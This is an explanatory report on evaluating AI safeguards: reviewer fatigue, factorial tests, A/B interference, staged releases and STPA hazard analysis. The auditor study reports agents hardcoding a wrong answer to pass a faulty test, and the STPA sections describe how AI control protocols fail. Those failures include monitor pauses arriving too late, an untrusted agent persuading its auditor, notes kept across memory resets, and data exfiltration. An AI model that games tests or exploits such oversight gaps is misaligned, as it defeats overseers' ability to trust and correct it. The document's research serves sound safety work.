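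The rules worked badly mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule. Perhaps people who had set rules felt protected and saw the prompts as a formality, but the study didn't test that. The approval rates also aren't directly comparable, since anyone who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it.

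This experiment provides little evidence about fatigue, because participants finished in about 11 minutes and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. It does contradict Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. There still seems to be no controlled study in which people review agents' actions for several hours, with enough known errors to plot a fatigue curve.

### When errors become rare

A guard or filter also changes which cases the reviewer sees. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting reinforces whichever answer most people give.

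The same thing could happen to someone who checks an AI assistant's drafts, though the evidence comes from medical images. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and the reviewer misses a quarter of them, so 25 get through. A new filter then removes 80 of the errors. Because errors are now rarer, the reviewer misses half of the remaining 20, so 10 get through. The filter has reduced harm by 60%, rather than the 80% it would have achieved if the reviewer still missed only a quarter.

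The filter can do harm in this way only if the reviewer starts missing more than five times as large a share of errors as before, which is impossible if the reviewer already missed 25%. In general, a filter that removes a fraction *f* of errors can backfire like this only if the reviewer previously missed less than a fraction 1 − *f* of the errors they reviewed. The danger is therefore greatest when the filter removes few errors and the reviewer previously missed very few.

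The mix of cases can also cause the opposite mistake. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each classified 150 of the galaxy images that a model had passed on to humans. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy became less accurate on that type. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that these people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. The students in the blood-cell experiment knew the proportions in advance, which may be why their errors went the other way. A reviewer's accuracy on a random sample therefore may not hold for the cases a guard escalates.

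The problem remains when the reviewer is a model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written financial briefs. In nearly every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near the error rate at which checking stopped being worth its stated cost.

Suppose a reviewer is instructed to minimise total cost, where a check costs 1 unit and a missed error costs 50. Checking is worthwhile only when more than 2% of drafts contain an error, so a safeguard that reduces errors from 3% to 1% would make the reviewer stop checking. If the checks had caught every error, the share of drafts with a missed error would rise from zero to 1%. A team that counted only missed errors would see the safeguard backfire, even though the reviewer had followed instructions. Unlike a simple balancing loop, this response can reverse the safeguard's effect because the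 reviewer reacts to the quality of the drafts and not to the harm that gets through.

The experiment used one model and provides no direct evidence about people. However, people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also described adjusting their checks to the stakes and the time available. Some had decided that a task didn't deserve more attention.

### Telling agents about an auditor

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how agents respond when told that someone is watching. They put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three, using seven models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to write a short program and pass five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. In one task, for example,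 a test wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year, and an agent could cheat by writing the wrong answer for that year into its code.

The agents shared a team chat but had instructions not to discuss their tasks. The researchers controlled a fourth agent, which either announced that it had cheated, announced that it had honestly reported the faulty test, or stayed silent. Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor reviewed the chat. This gave six conditions, with ten teams per model in each.

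The researchers preregistered a prediction that agents would discuss their tasks less when they expected an auditor, but the agents discussed them more.

| | No auditor mentioned | Auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Posted about own task | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Cheated, after the fourth agent admitted cheating | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Cheated, after it reported the test honestly | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Cheated, when it stayed silent | 64.3% | 61.4% |

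The increase in posts is based on small numbers, as about 20 agents posted without the auditor and 40 with one. DeepSeek accounted for 43 of those 60 agents but only 5 of the 20 extra ones. Among the other six models, the number of agents that posted rose from 1 to 16, so the increase wasn't limited to DeepSeek.

Ozer and colleagues think that the agents treated the auditor as an audience rather than a threat. Most posts pointed out the faulty test, and several were addressed to "the team lead". A chat that an auditor reads may look like a proper place to report a problem. If so, the agents broke the rule about the chat to be honest about the task, and an operator might well prefer this to the agents saying nothing.

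The fall in cheating is less certain, because the researchers treated that comparison as exploratory and the warning was about the chat, not the code. Cheating fell by 5.7 points on average. Neither Claude model ever cheated, and GPT and Gemini nearly always did, so almost all of the fall must come from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The average fall for those three would be about 13 points, and a team using one of the other four models should probably expect almost no change.

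Telling models that they are being observed doesn't always change what they do. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models mentioned a hint in their reasoning 21.8% of the time when told that someone was observing that reasoning, and 20.7% of the time otherwise. Chance could easily explain this difference.

### Counting the neighbouring behaviour and the work

The auditor reduced cheating but increased forbidden posts, so researchers who counted only one or the other would reach opposite conclusions about whether it helped. Evaluations of oversight therefore need to report related behaviour as well as the behaviour the oversight targets. The same applies to evaluations of human reviewers, which is why Yan reported completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

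The reviewer's workload belongs in the same table. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The first system therefore needs about a third more review, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a suitable design for such an evaluation. In it, 80 reviewers make 960 decisions, and the researchers record approvals of unsafe and legitimate requests, decision time, workload and confidence.

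Review time and workload are hard to interpret without cases whose right answer is known. A quick approval may mean that the reviewer is tired or that the case was easy. Counts of problems found are also hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-made video advertisements, one reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when an AI monitor's findings were on screen and in 19% when they were hidden. The findings may have helped the reviewer notice real faults or led them to mark faults that weren't there.

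The online shop could apply this when it lowers its threshold for human approval of refunds from 200 euros to 50. It would count wrongly issued refunds, honest customers who were refused, and refunds that the assistant split into amounts below 50 euros. It would also record how many minutes the employee spends on each case and plant some refund requests that it knows to be wrong. If wrong refunds fell but the employee caught fewer of the planted requests above 200 euros than before, the shop would know that the new rule was making the review of large refunds less effective.

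## Experiments that measure interactions and feedback

The online shop's assistant has five parts that its owner can switch on or off: a safety prompt (A), an output filter (B), a memory of earlier conversations (C), access to the refund tool (D) and human review (E). Memory and tool access aren't safety interventions, but either could change how well the other three work. The owner wants to know how each part affects the rate of harmful outcomes and which parts change one another's effects.

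### Five factors in 6, 16 or 32 configurations

Testing five parts one at a time takes six configurations: a baseline with everything off and five with a single part on. A full factorial experiment tests all 2⁵ = 32 combinations and can estimate every interaction. A half fraction tests 16 of the 32 combinations.

The one-at-a-time test has the fewest configurations, but it needs three times as many replies as either factorial design to estimate an effect with the same precision. If a tester divides a fixed number of replies equally among its six configurations, each estimate of an effect compares one sixth of the replies with another sixth. In either factorial design, every part is on for half of the replies and off for the other half, so every reply helps estimate all five effects.

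The one-at-a-time test can still take less time when one part of the system, such as human review, is slow. It uses human review in one of its six configurations, while the half fraction uses it in 8 of 16. With 500 requests per configuration and one minute per review, a reviewer would spend about 8 hours on the one-at-a-time test and about 67 hours on the half fraction.

To choose the 16 configurations, write +1 for a part that is on and −1 for a part that is off. List all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and then set E to the product of their four signs:

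$$E = ABCD, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad I = ABCDE.$$

Here *I* is a column of +1s. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by E gives the second, because a sign times itself is +1. The rule selects the 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 configurations with one, three or five parts on.

Testing only 16 configurations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Multiplying both sides of *I* = ABCDE by AB gives AB = CDE, so in every configuration the signs of A and B have the same product as the signs of C, D and E. Any estimate of the interaction between the safety prompt and the filter therefore also includes the three-way interaction among memory, tools and review. In the same way, A is aliased with BCDE.

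If interactions among three or more parts are negligible, the 16 results are just enough to estimate the overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions. If they aren't negligible, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose harm occurs in 8% of conversations when memory and the refund tool are on and nobody reviews the refunds, and never otherwise. The safety prompt and the filter do nothing at all. Two of the 16 configurations have memory and the tool without review, one with only the prompt added and one with only the filter added. The average harm rates are then:

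| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt off | 0% | 2% |
| Safety prompt on | 2% | 0% |

An analyst would calculate an interaction of 0 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −4 percentage points, and might conclude that each safeguard does harm unless the other is present. Two more tests with memory and the tool on and no review, one with both the prompt and filter on and one with both off, would correct this by showing 8% harm each time. The three-update failures that Zhang and colleagues found show that such cases occur in agents.

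### A full factorial on a real agent

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Each component was a block of instructions in the system prompt, covering planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning or reflection on earlier steps. The agents answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. The experiment measured performance, not safety, but it is a rare chance to compare the designs on the same data.

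The table shows each component's effect in points out of 100. The last column uses only the 16 configurations with one, three or five components.

| Component | Added to a bare agent | Added to an agent with tools only | Average over all 32 | Average over the half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +23.7 | – | +16.2 | +15.8 |
| Reasoning | +5.2 | −6.7 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Reflection | +0.3 | −7.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
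| Memory | +2.8 | −10.4 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Planning | −3.7 | −8.0 | −3.3 | −5.1 |

The half fraction gave the correct direction for all five main effects, and its largest error was under 2 points. The two one-at-a-time tests gave conflicting results for memory, reasoning and reflection. Part of that conflict comes from an unusually high baseline score. The agent with only tools scored 28.4 in this run but averaged 23.3 over ten runs with different random seeds. Over those ten runs, adding memory lowered its score by only 0.6 points, and adding reflection lowered it by 4.0. A one-at-a-time test uses the same baseline in every comparison, so an unusually high baseline score makes every addition look worse than it is.

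The half fraction did less well on interactions. It gave an interaction of +5.8 points between reasoning and reflection, compared with +3.1 over all 32 configurations. The difference of 2.7 points comes from the three-way interaction among planning, tools and memory, which the half fraction can't separate from the interaction between reasoning and reflection. Chance may have produced much of that difference.

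Liu found that a model with only the separate effects of five agent components explained 91.6% of the variance between configurations and predicted left-out configurations better than a model with pairwise interactions. He concludes that developers can judge components separately. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variance, partly because agents without that component lacked the instructions for submitting an answer. Among the 16 configurations with tools, the separate effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variance. Because each configuration was run only once, we can't tell how much of the remaining variance comes from interactions and how much from chance.

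Liu also warns against building an agent by adding whichever component helps most at each step. He says that on a set of mathematics problems, this method would stop with only tools added and 22% of answers correct. His own results contradict this, because adding reflection to tools raised the score to 33%, and adding reasoning as well raised it to 43%, the highest of any configuration he lists.

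### Eight configurations for four components

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller design in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. They tested four ways to help a coding agent write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates rock and fluids underground: document search (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files (S), the same check as an optional tool (X), and a page of notes in the prompt (M).

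To look for joint effects without running all 16 combinations, the researchers ran the eight given by *I* = RSXM, three times each. The main effects are not confounded with two-way interactions, but each two-way interaction is aliased with another, as RS is with XM. If search and the stopping check helped only together, the researchers would detect the gain but couldn't distinguish it from a joint effect of the optional check and the notes.

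Document search lowered the score by 3.7 points out of 100, and the other three main effects were about 1 point or less. The combined RS and XM interaction was −2.1 points, which is larger in magnitude than every main effect except document search, but could easily be chance.

Ho and colleagues then tested a configuration that was not among the eight, with everything on except search. Adding up the main effects gives a forecast of 92.3, and the configuration scored 91.1, a difference within the variation between runs. The agent with no help scored almost the same, 91.0. On ten harder tasks, however, the configuration scored 78.3 and the unaided agent 72.0, because the additions prevented a few complete failures. An experiment on easy tasks can estimate interactions correctly and still miss the main benefit.

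Experiments need more runs when factors have more settings. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crossed six factors in 144 runs but repeated none of them, so it can't show how much a result varies by chance. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 prompt components with only 21 prompts, each containing exactly three of the components. Because every prompt has the same number of components, this design can rank them but can't show whether adding any of them is better than leaving it out.

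### Why interactions need more data

Suppose *N* independent replies are divided equally among the four cells of a 2×2 experiment, and the outcome of a single reply has variance σ². A main effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 replies each. An interaction adds and subtracts four averages of *N*/4 replies each. Their standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{int}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

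The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its standard error must shrink by a factor of four to give equally clear evidence. Standard errors fall with the square root of the sample size, so this takes 4² = 16 times as many replies.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made the figure well known in a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In an example from the post, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect but only about an 11% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If the study does find the interaction significant, the estimate must be at least 2.8 times the true size, because smaller estimates wouldn't reach significance.

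The factor of 16 depends on how much the second factor changes the safeguard's effect. The next table compares the total sample needed with that of a simple two-group test of the safeguard. The last column gives the sample sizes for the shop, where the two-group test needs about 12,000 replies to detect a fall from 5 leaks per thousand to 2.

| Second factor's influence on the safeguard's effect | Total sample | Replies for the shop |
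|---|---|---|
| Reverses it completely | 1× | 12,000 |
| Cancels it | 4× | 48,000 |
| Cuts it by 70% | about 8× | 98,000 |
| Halves it | 16× | 192,000 |

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a matching example in which the required sample rises from 100 subjects to 800 when the effect drops by 70%. The first row matters most for safety because it shows that when a second factor turns a benefit into an equal harm, detecting the change takes no more data than detecting the benefit did. The interactions that need much more data are mostly those that make a safeguard somewhat weaker.

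Some statisticians object that detecting an interaction takes no more data than detecting a main effect, but one version of this argument compares a main effect with an interaction twice as large. *Most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) discusses this version, which comes from a methodology centre at Penn State and holds that main effects and interactions are equally easy to detect if their regression coefficients are the same size. This is true when the analyst codes the settings as +1 and −1, but with that coding a coefficient of 2 points means a main effect of 4 points or an interaction of 8.

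All these calculations count independent observations. Krishnamachari warns against counting a million data packets from one simulated network as a million experiments, because they all come from a single experiment. Fifty replies to one customer who has learned a trick are not independent either, so the shop should calculate one figure per customer and compare those figures. He also advises running configurations in random order. Otherwise, an update from the model provider halfway through might coincide with the switch from one configuration to the next.

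### Finding failures in few tests

If a team only wants to know whether any two safeguards cause problems together, it can use a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of settings for every pair of safeguards at least once. Ten on/off safeguards form 45 pairs, each with four combinations of settings, and six tests can cover all 180 cases.

| Test | Safeguards that are on |
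|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Each safeguard is on in three of the last five tests, and no two safeguards are on in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of safeguards is on together in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each pair also has a test with the first safeguard on and the second off, and another with the reverse. Both are off in test 1.

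If only test 2 fails, and the cause is a pair of safeguards that are both on, the pair must be 1 and 6, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4, because every other pair that is on in that test is also on together in a test that passed. Three more tests would identify which pair caused the failure.

Six results are too few to estimate even the ten main effects, and a covering array doesn't measure how large an effect is. It can also miss a failure if a third safeguard happens to block the harm in the one test that contains the dangerous pair, or if no request uses both safeguards at once. If the failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a tester needs about 300 conversations in each test for a 95% chance of seeing it.

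### A coin flip for each safeguard

In *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) study a design that is easy to run in software. Each unit receives a random combination of treatments, and the experimenter chooses only the probability of each treatment, called its dosage. They based the design on laboratory work in which biologists expose cells to a mixture of genetic changes and each cell takes up a random combination. They prove that a dosage of one half is close to the best choice for estimating main effects, pairwise interactions or higher-order interactions up to a fixed limit.

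The shop could randomly turn each safeguard on or off for each customer, with equal probability. With five safeguards, one customer in 32 would get none of them. The shop could instead give each safeguard to 90% of customers, but then only 1% would lack any given two, and estimating an interaction would take about eight times as many customers. If going without safeguards could cause serious harm, simulated customers are a better choice.

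### Studies with real users

Vishwarupe and colleagues have proposed but not run a user study based on the four system prompts from their transcript experiment. Each participant would use the same model with all four prompts (plain chatbot, ask first, plan and confirm, and verification). The tasks would contain constraints that the user doesn't mention, such as a dietary requirement when planning a trip.

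The researchers would measure whether the result satisfies the hidden constraints and how often the user, rather than the system, has to correct a misunderstanding. They would compare participants' confidence with the system's accuracy, and ask participants afterwards to explain what the system did and why. They would publish the hypotheses, exclusion rules and stopping point in advance.

People get better with practice, so the protocol varies the order of the prompts with a Latin square, in which every prompt appears once in each position. One such square is:

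| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Plain | Ask | Verify | Plan |
| Group 2 | Ask | Plan | Plain | Verify |
| Group 3 | Plan | Verify | Ask | Plain |
| Group 4 | Verify | Plain | Plan | Ask |

In this version, every prompt also follows every other prompt exactly once. That spreads out carry-over, the influence of an earlier condition on a later one, but doesn't remove it. Someone who has just used the verification prompt may keep checking answers with the plain chatbot, which would make the two prompts look more alike than they are. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, though this leaves out three quarters of the data. They would also need to repeat the study with other models, because the verification prompt's effect in the transcripts differed so much between Claude and GPT-4o.

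### When both groups share a model

An ordinary A/B test assigns users at random and assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's result. This assumption is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It fails if a company retrains a shared model on data from both groups.

Suppose the shop retrains its assistant every week on customers' conversations. A new prompt directly reduces flattering replies by *a* = 10 percentage points. The training data then contains fewer flattering replies, so the next model produces fewer of them too, with a loop gain of *g* = 0.5. If the shop used the prompt for every customer, flattery would eventually fall by 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points.

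In the A/B test, half of the customers get the prompt, but everyone gets the same retrained model. If $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the reductions in the treatment and control groups, then

$$y_T = a + g\,\frac{y_T+y_C}{2}, \qquad y_C = g\,\frac{y_T+y_C}{2}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $y_T - y_C = a$. The reductions settle at 15 and 5 points, a difference of 10. The difference would be 10 whatever the loop gain was, because the shared model changes both groups equally. So however long the test runs, it measures only the direct effect, not the closed-loop effect.

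*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) calls this error "symbiosis bias" and reports evidence of it from a large test on a global recommendation service. The estimated effect in this linear example still has the right direction, but that isn't guaranteed. *BAFF* (2026) describes online advertising auctions, where only the winning advertisement produces training data. Each bidding model therefore influences what the other learns, and an operator may keep the worse model.

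One remedy is to train a separate model on each group's data. This removes the shared loop but leaves each model with less data, which *BAFF* reports measurably harms models in advertising. If the shop gave its new prompt to 1% of customers, the model for that group might be worse only because it was trained on so few conversations. The shop could make the comparison fairer by training the control model on an equally small sample, but then neither model would match the one it plans to release.

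*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training on all the data, weighted to resemble what one group alone would have produced. The weights come from a second model that estimates how likely each data point was to come from the treatment or control group. Weighting can't recover kinds of conversation that never occurred in the test.

### Randomising groups or periods

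Customers can also influence one another through a shared employee. If a stricter rule sends more refunds to that employee, he or she may become careless with both groups. The right unit to randomise depends on how customers influence one another.

| How one customer's treatment affects another | What to randomise | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Through a retrained model | Groups that each have their own model | Less training data for each model |
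| Through a tired reviewer | Sites with separate reviewers, or periods | Few sites, or carry-over between periods |
| Through customers who share tricks | Communities that rarely talk to one another | Tricks may still spread |

Randomising whole sites greatly reduces the amount of independent evidence, because customers at one site share an employee, a region and a type of product. If each site has *m* customers and outcomes within a site have a correlation of ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 20 sites with 500 customers each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, so the 10,000 customers provide about as much information as 1,670 independent ones. With any number of customers per site, those 20 sites could not provide more information than 2,000 independent customers. Adding sites would therefore help far more than adding customers at each site.

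A shop with only one site can randomly assign each week to the new rule or the old rule and apply that rule to everyone. Random assignment avoids a fixed pattern that could coincide with paydays or sales. This design suits effects that appear and fade quickly, such as a long review queue.

Carry-over limits how short the periods can be. If an employee's habits move halfway to their new level each day, an eighth of the original difference remains after three days. The shop could use two-week periods and discard the first three days of each. This method doesn't work if customers learn a trick they never forget, or if the model has already learned from the previous period's conversations.

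### How long to run a trial

Suppose a filter prevents 10 leaks a week at first, but customers gradually learn to get round it and the benefit falls towards 5. If the gap between the current benefit and 5 halves every month, the average benefit over a three-month trial is 7.1 leaks a week. The average for the third month alone is 5.9, which is a better forecast of the long-run benefit. The shop should therefore plot the effect week by week and continue the trial while the effect is still changing. After the release, it can leave a small random group without the filter for several more months if the harm is mild enough to make that acceptable.

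Companies often release a change in stages, to a few users first and then to more. Each stage needs enough use to reveal the failures that matter. A company needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. If 1% of its traffic is 1,000 conversations a day, a stage limited to 1% of traffic must last about a month.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes, which the company had fixed by 20 April. One was a system prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, broader tests later found that the instruction lowered quality by 3%.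 The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline that Anthropic found hard to distinguish from normal variation.

According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own checks missed the problems because employees used different builds from the public, the tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop, and a caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic promised to use the public build more widely inside the company, test every system prompt change on each model, and release changes gradually, observing them for a set period before expanding the release.

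The complaints were about quality, not safety, and it's unclear from the accounts whether the three changes interacted. Slower releases wouldn't prevent the confusion if several changes still overlapped. A developer could avoid much of it by choosing the users for each change independently and at random. With two changes, each given to 10% of a million users, about 10,000 people would have both. Comparing them with users who had only one change or neither would give estimates of each change's effect and of the interaction between them.

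### A testing procedure

The shop can combine these designs, starting with cheap tests of many factors and ending with expensive tests of a few. It first chooses which factors to test based on the mechanisms it suspects. For example, the safety prompt may make filtering easier, and memory may help a customer get around both the prompt and the filter. This approach can miss factors that interact through a mechanism nobody suspects. Factors may also overlap. Ho and colleagues tested the same file check both as an optional tool and as a condition for finishing, and they warn that this makes the optional tool's effect harder to isolate.

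The shop next runs the screen, using a covering array to look for failures or a half fraction to estimate effects. With 16 configurations and 500 requests in each, the standard error on ordinary traffic would be about 1.6 leaks per thousand for a main effect and 3.2 for an interaction. These errors are too large to be useful when the original rate is 5 per thousand. Using difficult requests that succeed 30% of the time would give standard errors of about 1 and 2 percentage points, but a safeguard's effect on difficult requests may not predict its effect on ordinary ones. Aliasing can also lead the shop to pursue the wrong interaction.

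The shop then runs a larger 2×2 experiment, with new data, on any pair that looks important. New data are needed because the largest interaction in a screen is usually an overestimate, partly produced by chance. In Liu's first run, reasoning and reflection each seemed to hurt an agent with tools but did little harm together, an interaction of 12.6 points. Over ten runs, the interaction was 4.5 points. Chance can also make an interaction look small in the screen, so pairs with a plausible and dangerous mechanism should get the larger test whatever the screen shows.

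After that, the shop tests the exact configuration it intends to release, with the same model version, prompt wording and order of steps. Before running the test, it should write down the forecast from the earlier experiments, since a large error would suggest a missing interaction. To claim that a change does no harm, the shop needs an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. A good result covers only the requests in the test. The test also can't capture responses that take months, so the shop follows it with a staged release and, where feedback loops make it necessary, a trial on whole sites or periods.

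Earlier results may no longer hold after an update to the model or scaffold. In Liu's experiment, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score by 7.2 points on the 8B model but raised it by 7.2 on the 70B model, in one run of each. Repeating the whole programme after each update would cost too much, so the shop can test the released configuration and then remove each of its five parts in turn. This again tests one part at a time, but starts from the configuration that customers use. The shop should run the old and new versions side by side, because customers and attackers may have changed since the last test. It should also compare each new version with a much older one, because ten updates that each raise the harm rate by 1 percentage point would all fall within a 2-point margin but together raise the rate by 10 points.

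## Hazard analysis of a whole deployment

The shop's testing procedure starts with a guess about which factors might affect one another. Leveson's hazard-analysis method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), makes that guess more systematic. The analyst works from a description of the system without having to run it, so the analysis can begin before anyone has built the safeguard.

### The four steps of STPA

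Suppose a company has a coding agent that edits its shared code and a monitor that can pause the agent.

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system find unacceptable, such as losing control of the company's code. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Harmful code in the live product is a hazard because it does damage once a customer or an attacker triggers it. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint, in this case that harmful code must not reach the live product. Further constraints cover what should happen if it does, such as removing the code quickly and repairing the damage.

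The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what information comes back. The monitor can command the agent to pause, and it receives the log of the agent's actions as feedback. The diagram also includes the engineer who sets the agent's tasks, the reviewer who approves its code and the manager who chooses the monitor's alarm threshold. For each controller, the analyst notes its decision rule and its process model, the controller's current picture of what it controls. That picture can be wrong. For example, the monitor's records may list the agent as idle when the agent is still working.

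In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the pause |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent writes harmful code and the monitor lets it continue |
| Giving the command | The monitor pauses the agent halfway through moving a database, which corrupts the data |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor pauses the agent after the harmful code has gone live |
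| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | The agent restarts before anyone has removed the code |

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), who describe the procedure in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, sort the explanations into four classes. For the late pause, they could be:

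- The monitor raises the alarm at once, but company rules require two managers to approve a pause.
- The log reaches the monitor only when the agent's session ends.
- The monitor sends the pause promptly, but to the wrong copy of the agent.
- The agent stops, but an automated release system has already picked up its code.

### A correct pause that comes too late

Suppose the monitor takes 10 minutes to spot harmful code, a person takes 15 minutes to confirm the alarm, and the pause takes 1 minute to work. The pause also cancels any of the agent's changes that haven't gone live. But the release system puts new code live after 20 minutes, and the pause takes effect after 26, so it is too late to stop the harmful code from going live even though every part works as designed.

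Improving the monitor to catch 99% of harmful changes instead of 90% wouldn't help, because each pause would still arrive 6 minutes late. If the company held all releases for 30 minutes, the same improvement would stop 9 more of every 100 harmful changes. Holding releases without a monitor would only postpone the harm. A better monitor therefore helps only if releases are held long enough. A test on recorded sessions wouldn't show this, because a correct alarm would count as a success however late it came.

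An analyst who had drawn the control structure and asked about timing would have good reason to expect this interaction. The company could then measure the delays, or make the release system wait for the monitor's result.

### Checking a safety case

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the procedure to a system that already had a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Korbak and colleagues had sketched the argument for an AI company that uses an agent to run research experiments on confidential code. Because the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, it has a weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check the work, sends suspicious results to a human auditor, and resets the agent's memory between tasks.

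Mylius focused on one of six losses, the theft of intellectual property, and on one of 18 hazards, the agent sending confidential data to outsiders. He then worked out scenarios for four unsafe control actions, chosen to show a range of causes, not because they were the most important.

| Unsafe control action | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| The safety team shuts the agent down too late after an attempted theft | Pressure to finish valuable research leads the team to settle for extra monitoring |
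| The memory reset leaves information behind | The reset has a bug, and nothing checks whether it worked |
| The auditor clears a malicious piece of work | The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it |
| The agent keeps notes in files between resets | Code review doesn't look for patterns of small, frequent edits |

The auditor scenario requires an agent that can send persuasive text and an auditor who can be swayed by it. A company that tested its auditors only on code samples would overestimate how well they would perform against this agent.

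Mylius concludes that dealing with such factors would strengthen the safety case. That is plausible, but finding factors that the sketch missed is a weak test of STPA, because Korbak and colleagues never meant the sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't count the missed factors, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same ones.

He also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to apply STPA to the reliability of a service. According to Google, doing the analysis at the start would probably have exposed defects in time to prevent at least four major incidents. This suggests that the method can be worth the staff time, although the estimate is the company's own and was made in hindsight.

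### Three methods applied to one laboratory

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI laboratory, which they reconstructed from documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They used STPA and two related methods. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback before anyone examines the running system. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work and in the technology could combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed.

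With STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published plans. The documents describe four important tasks without naming anyone who performs them:

- keeping the rules on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
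- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents name an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they name nobody who can cut back its use. Companies may well have assigned these jobs privately, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But outsiders can't check whether anyone has the authority to order a pause, and they need to know this to evaluate a safety argument that relies on one.

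The STPA work identified the late-pause problem in a realistic setting. Published descriptions include a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a flagged interaction, and some agents work for hours or a whole day at a time. If the monitor reads a ten-hour session only after it ends, a harmful action in the first minute goes unexamined for almost ten hours. The monitor's risk score may also arrive after a reviewer has approved the code and the company has merged it.

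The FRAM analysis produced four patterns in which safeguards weaken gradually or suddenly. In one, a laboratory makes many small, reasonable choices. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. All these choices come from the same pressures for speed and convenience, so several safeguards weaken together.

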